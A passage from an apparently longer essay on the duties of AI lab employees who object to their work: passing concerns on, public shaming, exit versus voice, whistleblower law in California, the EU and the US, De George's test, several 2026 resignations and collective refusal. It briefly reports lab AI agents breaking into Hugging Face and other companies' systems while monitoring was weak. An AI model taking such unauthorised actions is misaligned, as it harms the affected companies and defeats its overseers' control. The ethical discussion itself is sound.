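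The survey was small, relied on volunteers, and didn't ask about AI catastrophe. The respondents were also at the start of their careers, when refusing a job is hardest. The same explanations are a weaker excuse for an experienced researcher than for a student with no income.

### Handing the concern to someone else

People in a long chain of work can also recognise a danger and leave it for others to deal with. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems used against human trafficking. One developer said that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology, because its creator can never know how people will use it. Another participant, who analyses intelligence from the dark web, pointed to several layers of checking and said that the courts would decide in the end.

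Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that early design choices limit what people further along can see. A court can't easily question a risk score if nobody recorded how the system produced it. Other participants dealt with such problems themselves. Frontline staff wanted one team to collect photographs of workers, but the team decided not to because the photographs could put the workers in danger. Another participant wanted to involve the people the tool would affect, but had neither the money nor the connections.

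Passing a concern on can be the right thing to do. A lab engineer who finds a weakness in a model should usually report it to the security team instead of trying to fix it alone. But she has done her part only if the people she tells understand the concern and have the power to act on it. If she knows that the security team has no authority to delay a release, sending it a message and forgetting about the problem isn't enough.

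### Should people in the industry be shamed?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks critics of AI are far too ready to make excuses for the people who build it. In the 2025 discussion of Nate Soares's essay on courage, he called for the public to stigmatise and ostracise people who lead, fund, lobby for or work in the industry, including safety staff at the labs. He said that those who later blew the whistle could earn forgiveness.

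Miller argues that ordinary people judge other people rather than abstract forces, so a critic who says a lab may kill everyone's children but stays friendly with its engineers will seem insincere. He also thinks that ten years of polite persuasion have failed, and that laws work best when people already find the conduct shameful. His examples include the campaigns against slavery and landmines.

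Several people in the discussion agreed that the work might be an atrocity but refused to call everyone who does it evil. A person can do something terrible in one setting without being cruel or dishonest in general. The Anthropic researcher with the 25% estimate argued that people who don't believe the work does the harm Miller fears usually break no moral rule by choosing it. Another participant replied that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owes its victims something, even if she didn't know. The Anthropic researcher then conceded that it can be reasonable to accuse lab staff of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that either can be a serious moral failing. On that view, blame depends on what each person did to find out about the harm, which a campaign against the whole industry ignores.

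An OpenAI researcher who works on making AI behave as intended said that the tactic wouldn't work on him. He found the Nazi comparisons in the discussion abhorrent, and they left him less willing to talk to the people who made them. Another critic warned that a movement most people still find strange loses credibility when it calls its opponents evil. Miller answered that most people are already worried about AI.

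A milder version of the quarrel took place two years earlier. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, not to judge safety staff at large labs for their choice of employer unless invited to, because outsiders often don't know a person's reasons and unsolicited criticism is rarely well received. One reader replied that this rule would also protect people in plainly harmful jobs, such as cigarette advertising. Another described a developer at Anthropic who put the chance of doom at 50%, worked on capabilities and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. If that account is accurate, the developer could hardly claim not to know about the danger.

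The same thread contains a good argument for criticising people politely but directly, which is that they may not know others think their work is harmful. After a serious conversation about the danger, an engineer who refuses to look into it has a much weaker excuse. Insults don't weaken the excuse unless they come with an argument.

### What would show whether stigma works?

Studies of other industries give Miller some support. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed earlier campaigns that urged investors to sell their shares in industries such as tobacco, to see what the campaign against fossil fuels might achieve. Nearly all had successfully lobbied for laws restricting the companies. But the campaigns targeted companies rather than junior employees, and the tobacco laws might have come anyway as people learned how deadly smoking was.

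Stigma can also make hiring more expensive. In a survey that the economist Robert Frank published in 1996, Cornell University students said they would want, on average, about $24,000 more a year to write advertisements for Camel cigarettes than for the American Cancer Society, though what they would later accept may differ. Abdalla and colleagues also cite a 2019 CNBC report in which former recruiters said Facebook had struggled to hire since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, though its workforce kept growing.

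The worry that shame drives out conscientious people also has support. The economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found in 2020 that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more and that, in their experiment, it attracted the participants who least minded acting immorally. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are very worried about the risk, and public shaming drives out 100 of those and 40 of the rest. If the lab can't replace them, it has lost 14% of its researchers and will probably move more slowly. But the share who are very worried has fallen from 20% to about 12%, and it would fall further if the lab filled the vacancies with people who don't care what others think. Whether the shaming does good overall depends on how much the worried researchers were restraining the lab.

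Researchers could test this more directly by giving some computer science students an argument that frontier AI is dangerous, others the same argument with a condemnation of the people who build it, and a third group neither. Over the next year they could record who applied to the labs and how worried those applicants were about safety. If the condemnation reduced applications and the remaining applicants were no less worried, Miller would have a much better case. Researchers could also ask lab staff whether hearing such condemnation made them more or less willing to raise concerns with their managers.

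## Should those who object stay and speak up, or leave?

A person at a frontier lab who decides that its work is wrong, and that she has no good excuse for her part in it, can try to change what the lab does or stop working there. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation declines. Leaving is simple, but managers may never learn why she left. If she complains, she can explain the problem, and managers are less likely to ignore her if they think she might leave. Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, the members who care most are often the first to go, and those who stay complain less.

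An objector at a lab has at least six options.

| Option | Does it end her part in the work? | Who learns of her objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Object inside | No | Her managers, perhaps the board |
| Refuse a task | Yes, for that task | Her managers and her team |
| Act with colleagues | Only if they stop work | Executives, and often the public |
| Disclose a danger | No | A regulator or the public |
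| Resign quietly | Yes | Almost nobody |
| Resign in public | Yes | Anyone who follows the news |

There is a case for speaking up before resigning, because someone who has left can't raise a concern at the next meeting. The exception is when the work she would do in the meantime is seriously wrong, though she can sometimes refuse that work without resigning. For example, an engineer who thinks it reckless to train agents to hack can decline that project and stay to argue against it, if her manager will give her something else to do.

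Leaving a lab also differs from switching to another brand of car, because a researcher who resigns is still exposed to whatever the lab builds. Hirschman noticed that people in this position can talk themselves into staying however bad things get, because they fear that things would be worse without them. He took an example from Lyndon Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War could say so in meetings, but their colleagues came to expect the objection and discounted it. Hirschman also thought that a dangerous government might need a few such people to stay, so that someone sensible would be present during a crisis. Safety staff at a lab could be in either position, and they may find it hard to tell which.

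### Two letters

In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Stars and Stripes (2024), they said that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, and that the public has to rely on insiders because few rules govern the technology. They asked the labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also wanted a promise not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. That promise would be the hardest for a company to make, because its staff would judge when the other routes had failed.

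The letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Executives could sign easily because the letter didn't require them to stop anything. The letter is better evidence that people across the industry agree than that staff put pressure on their bosses.

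The agreement still had some value. Governments could no longer assume that everyone in the industry would fight a slowdown, and the letter may have contributed to that summer's training pauses. The signatories wanted government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily, and on 30 November, four months after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was still asking Congress for it. He also said that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

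### When staff had leverage

Google staff won a clearer victory in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

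Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025. It has since signed a deal with the Pentagon permitting "killer drones", according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, and the researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over it. Staff organised again in February 2026, when hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to stand with Anthropic against Pentagon demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that those demands covered domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The Maven protest thus changed a real decision, but for less than seven years, because Google could withdraw its promise by editing a web page. Staff who win a concession would do better to get it into a contract or a law, which other people can enforce. The Microsoft protests of 2025 also had a limited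 effect, since the company withdrew some services but kept most of the contract.

The strongest use of employee leverage at a frontier lab was to bring back a fired chief executive, not to make AI safer. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the directors left. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving.

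Staff who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would find this harder to copy, because a rival probably wouldn't offer 700 people jobs doing less. But they would need far fewer than 700 people if those who refused were the ones who knew how to do the training. The episode makes it difficult to claim that a lab's employees are powerless, since the staff overruled the board in less than a week on a question they cared about.

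### Objecting inside OpenAI

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees did what a conscientious person should do and were right about the weakness, but their warning didn't change the timetable.

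The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October had gone further. Mikita Balesni had argued that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. According to Hindustan Times, he discussed a proposal for such an agreement with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access.

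OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't say what the breach was. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that the accusations of leaking were probably false and that OpenAI wanted to make a point. That is an inference, and OpenAI may have unpublished evidence.

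The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and can't tell what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request is reasonable even if all three broke the rules, because staff who don't know what is forbidden will keep quiet about things that are allowed. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and wanted answers by 13 November.

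### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. The 2024 letter complained that this leaves out many of AI's dangers, because they don't involve breaking the law.

California has partly addressed this complaint. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could in a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The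 largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The act's special protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models may not, and an accountant almost certainly doesn't. Employees who don't qualify have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected law-breaking. The act protects reports to officials and managers, but not to newspapers.

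The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and can go to the press if the authorities don't act in time or if the whistleblower reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive requires a suspected breach of law, but the AI Act obliges makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. It is less clear how far the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco for a company based there.

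American federal law protects people who speak up only in some cases. One law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public. A tester might be able to use this law if she knew that her lab had falsely told investors it had tested a model thoroughly. Another law lets a person give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Neither law covers a danger that is lawful and honestly disclosed. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers that AI poses to public safety, as well as those who report violations of federal law.

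### When is disclosure permitted, and when is it a duty?

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known moral test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, with engineers in mind such as those who worked on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash. He thought an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

1. Her company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
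2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold. She needs documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right. She also needs good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

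Suppose one of the OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had kept copies of the executives' replies. Once he had also taken his warning to the board, De George would let him go public if he expected serious harm. Before the break-in, he probably would have had no duty to go public, because the messages would have shown that monitoring was weak but not that agents were about to escape. If he had then found the company planning another test with the same weakness, he would have had much better evidence and therefore a stronger duty.

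The test works less well for the risk of extinction. Nobody has documents that would convince an impartial observer that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so an employee who merely holds that opinion doesn't meet the fourth condition. She doesn't need to, because she can publish the opinion without revealing anything confidential. De George's duty applies to facts that outsiders can't discover, such as a falsified test result or a safeguard that the company claims to have and doesn't. His first condition also requires that a product "will" do harm, but when the possible harm is this large, a substantial chance of it should be enough.

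Astral Codex Ten points out a practical problem with the second and third conditions. If an employee complains to her managers and the same concern later appears in the press, the company can easily guess who was responsible. It can also check who has been opening the leaked documents unusually often. The more faithfully she follows De George's order, the easier she is to identify. The internal steps are still worth keeping, because managers sometimes do fix things, and a misguided disclosure can wreck a useful project or help a reckless rival. But she can talk to a lawyer before she complains, and where the law protects a confidential report to a regulator, she should usually try that before going to the press.

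### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but worked on it because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler. This was a race defence, and a good one given what he knew. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb programme, and he asked to leave.

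Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. The project went on without him, and he learned about the bombing of Hiroshima from the radio.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why other scientists stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and planned to argue about its use afterwards. Others feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, weren't troubled by the question and were content to let others decide. Some of those who stayed spoke up. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The petition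 went through official channels, Groves held it up, and Truman apparently never saw it.

So neither leaving nor speaking up changed the decision in 1945. Rotblat did have influence later, but it came from decades of work after he left. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and helped prepare the ground for arms-control treaties, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. His resignation lost most of its possible effect because he kept silent about his reasons, and colleagues who might have had the same doubts never heard the argument.

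His example is most useful for how he judged his own reasons. He had joined because of a particular rival, and when that rival dropped out, he didn't look for another reason to stay. A researcher who says she works at a lab only because a less careful lab would otherwise win should be able to say what news would make her leave.

### Three resignations in 2026

When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he was proud of his work there but that the "world is in peril" from AI and a series of connected crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". His letter made no specific request that Anthropic could have acted on.

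Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week with a much narrower complaint about advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and that a company selling advertising based on such conversations has an incentive to influence its users in ways nobody yet understands. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that she also feared the company would try to make people more dependent on the product. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is negligible could share her fear of manipulation. Altman defended advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT free. Both resignations got plenty of press coverage, but it is hard to name a decision that either company changed because of them.

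Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined that year because of its reputation for safety. Common Dreams quotes The Wall Street Journal's account that he found the company's safety efforts earnest, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He therefore objected to the race itself, which moving to a more careful employer couldn't fix. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so nobody could say he was trying to raise the company's value.

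His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, The Irish Times, 2026). They contained little that was new to people in the field. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public" (Huamani, 2026). Staff at several labs took the opportunity to urge executives to pause. Altman told his employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and four days after the resignation Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He and Altman committed their companies to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

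The timing suggests that Coxon contributed to these changes, but he probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The Irish Times describes how he might have had an effect, through colleagues who felt freer to speak. But the labs' models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, more than a thousand staff had already signed the July letter, and METR had just published its report on the attack, which Coxon called a "holy s—" moment for himself. The public promises came quickly, but the decisions took longer and are harder to trace to him. Anthropic did agree to let METR in. Constantin reports, citing the House Democrats' letter, that by late October OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. However, a series of security incidents had given OpenAI other reasons to do so. Anthropic's six-week delay came nearly three months after Coxon left, and after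 the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier departure from OpenAI had a smaller audience and a clearer result. He worked on forecasting and policy there, and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign its agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements that May, and about a week later OpenAI started releasing former staff from them. The complaint was about a document that reporters could print, that nobody wanted to defend, and that the company could easily fix. None of this is true of a demand to stop the race, which may be why a message read by 100 million people had less definite results.

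### Weighing the two

The best argument for leaving is that an engineer who thinks her work endangers everyone without justification stops adding to the danger when she quits, even if no one listens to her objections. If she stayed and argued against the work in meetings, she would still be helping to train the next model. Leaving doesn't undo what she has already contributed, and she may still owe something for it, such as an honest account of what she saw.

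A person can use resignation as a signal only once, and its strength depends on who resigns and what they give up. Outsiders learn nothing when an unknown payroll clerk leaves without explanation. Coxon had worked on the part of training that makes models powerful, had tried two labs and had lost money by leaving. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him in public while staying at Anthropic. Their support made it harder to dismiss him as one disaffected employee. In Hirschman's terms, people listened because of Coxon's exit and had reason to believe him because Hubinger and Marks used their voice.

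The usual argument for staying is that a replacement would care less. A commenter in the forum exchange *Do you work at an AI lab?* puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, but still advises lab workers to stay until many of them can press for a pause together. This argument is decent for a safety researcher but weaker for someone doing capabilities work, because her work while she waits helps build the AI she objects to.

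Some people stay so that they can raise the alarm in a crisis. The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* gives three reasons to doubt this plan. Labs will probably show their most sensitive results only to senior staff, a person can raise the alarm only once, and the signs of a crisis may be ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior engineer has a 70% chance of still being at the lab when the crisis comes, a 40% chance of seeing the evidence, a 50% chance of recognising it in time and a 30% chance of changing what happens. Multiplied together, these give her about a 4% chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is worth a great deal if her work in the meantime is harmless, but if she is speeding up the dangerous research, she needs to compare it with the risk she adds.

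Staying also makes it harder to judge when to leave. Salaries, friends and unvested shares make each new reason to stay easier to accept, and a person who has objected to several decisions without success may stop noticing problems with later ones. One safeguard is to check whether objections have changed any decisions. A safety researcher who has raised serious concerns for a year should be able to name something the lab did differently as a result. If she can name only meetings in which senior people listened carefully, then, like Johnson's officials, she is probably being heard without changing what is decided.

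In late 2026 many people inside the labs hadn't settled the question for themselves. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources and found researchers and executives divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Several workers questioned how seriously managers took safety.

### Why a joint refusal can be a duty

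Suppose a lab has 60 people who can carry out its largest training runs, but needs only 40 of them. If one person refuses to work on a reckless run, or even ten, it goes ahead on schedule. If 30 refuse, the lab has to postpone it. All 60 might think the run is reckless, and each might correctly think that refusing alone would change nothing. If they all kept working for that reason, the run would go ahead even though they all objected to it.

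An engineer can still be right to refuse alone, since she shouldn't take part in a serious wrong just because others will. But that reason concerns only her own conduct. The engineers can also prevent the run together, and people who can prevent a disaster without unreasonable sacrifice normally have to do so. This duty falls on them as a group, because none of them could prevent the run alone.

The philosopher Virginia Held answered this in 1970 with the example of passengers on an underground train who watch one man attack another. No single passenger could stop him, but several could do it together without much danger. Held thought that the passengers are to blame for not acting if it is obvious what they should do, and that even if it isn't obvious, they can be to blame for failing to organise themselves to decide. The engineers' duty therefore begins well before anyone refuses to work.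 Each should find out what the others think, say whether she would join in, and help them reach an agreement.

A conditional pledge removes most of the risk of refusing. Each engineer who signs promises to refuse the work if at least 30 of the 60 sign, and a lawyer keeps the names secret until that happens. If only 12 sign, nobody loses a job and the run goes ahead as it would have anyway. If 29 have signed, the next engineer's decision determines whether the group refuses.

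Astral Codex Ten explains that American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they haven't formed a recognised union. This covers action over whistleblower rules and the staffing of safety teams, and may cover action over research that would automate the employees' own jobs. It probably doesn't cover a strike against the risk of extinction, since extinction isn't specifically a workplace matter. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, who at a lab may include some of the people hardest to replace. Astral Codex Ten expects scarcity to protect top researchers better than the law does, because firing dozens of them at once would do a lab too much harm. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise.

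Acting together across labs would also weaken the race defence. If OpenAI's managers say they must build a model whose reasoning people can't read because Anthropic will otherwise build it first, staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse to build it too. Astral Codex Ten proposes this, and admits that such a deal may be borderline legal and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead. Those limits are serious, but two people with knowledge of the matter told The Irish Times that the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to slow down, and Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements between unions attract less scrutiny.

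A union can also use its power badly. One commenter in the forum exchange worries that a lab workers' union would put salaries ahead of safety, and OpenAI's staff used their collective power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive. Workers have a duty to join a collective refusal only if its aim is right and they have some reason to think it would help. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that her lab makes the race safer, has no duty to join a strike against training, though she might still join one to protect colleagues who report faults.

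Staff can stop a lab's work by refusing to do it, because the lab can't train its models without them, but they may not have this leverage for long. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. If a training run needs 60 people this year and six next year, the other 54 will no longer be able to stop it by refusing. Engineers who intend to act together if things get bad enough should therefore make their agreement now, while refusing would still stop the work.
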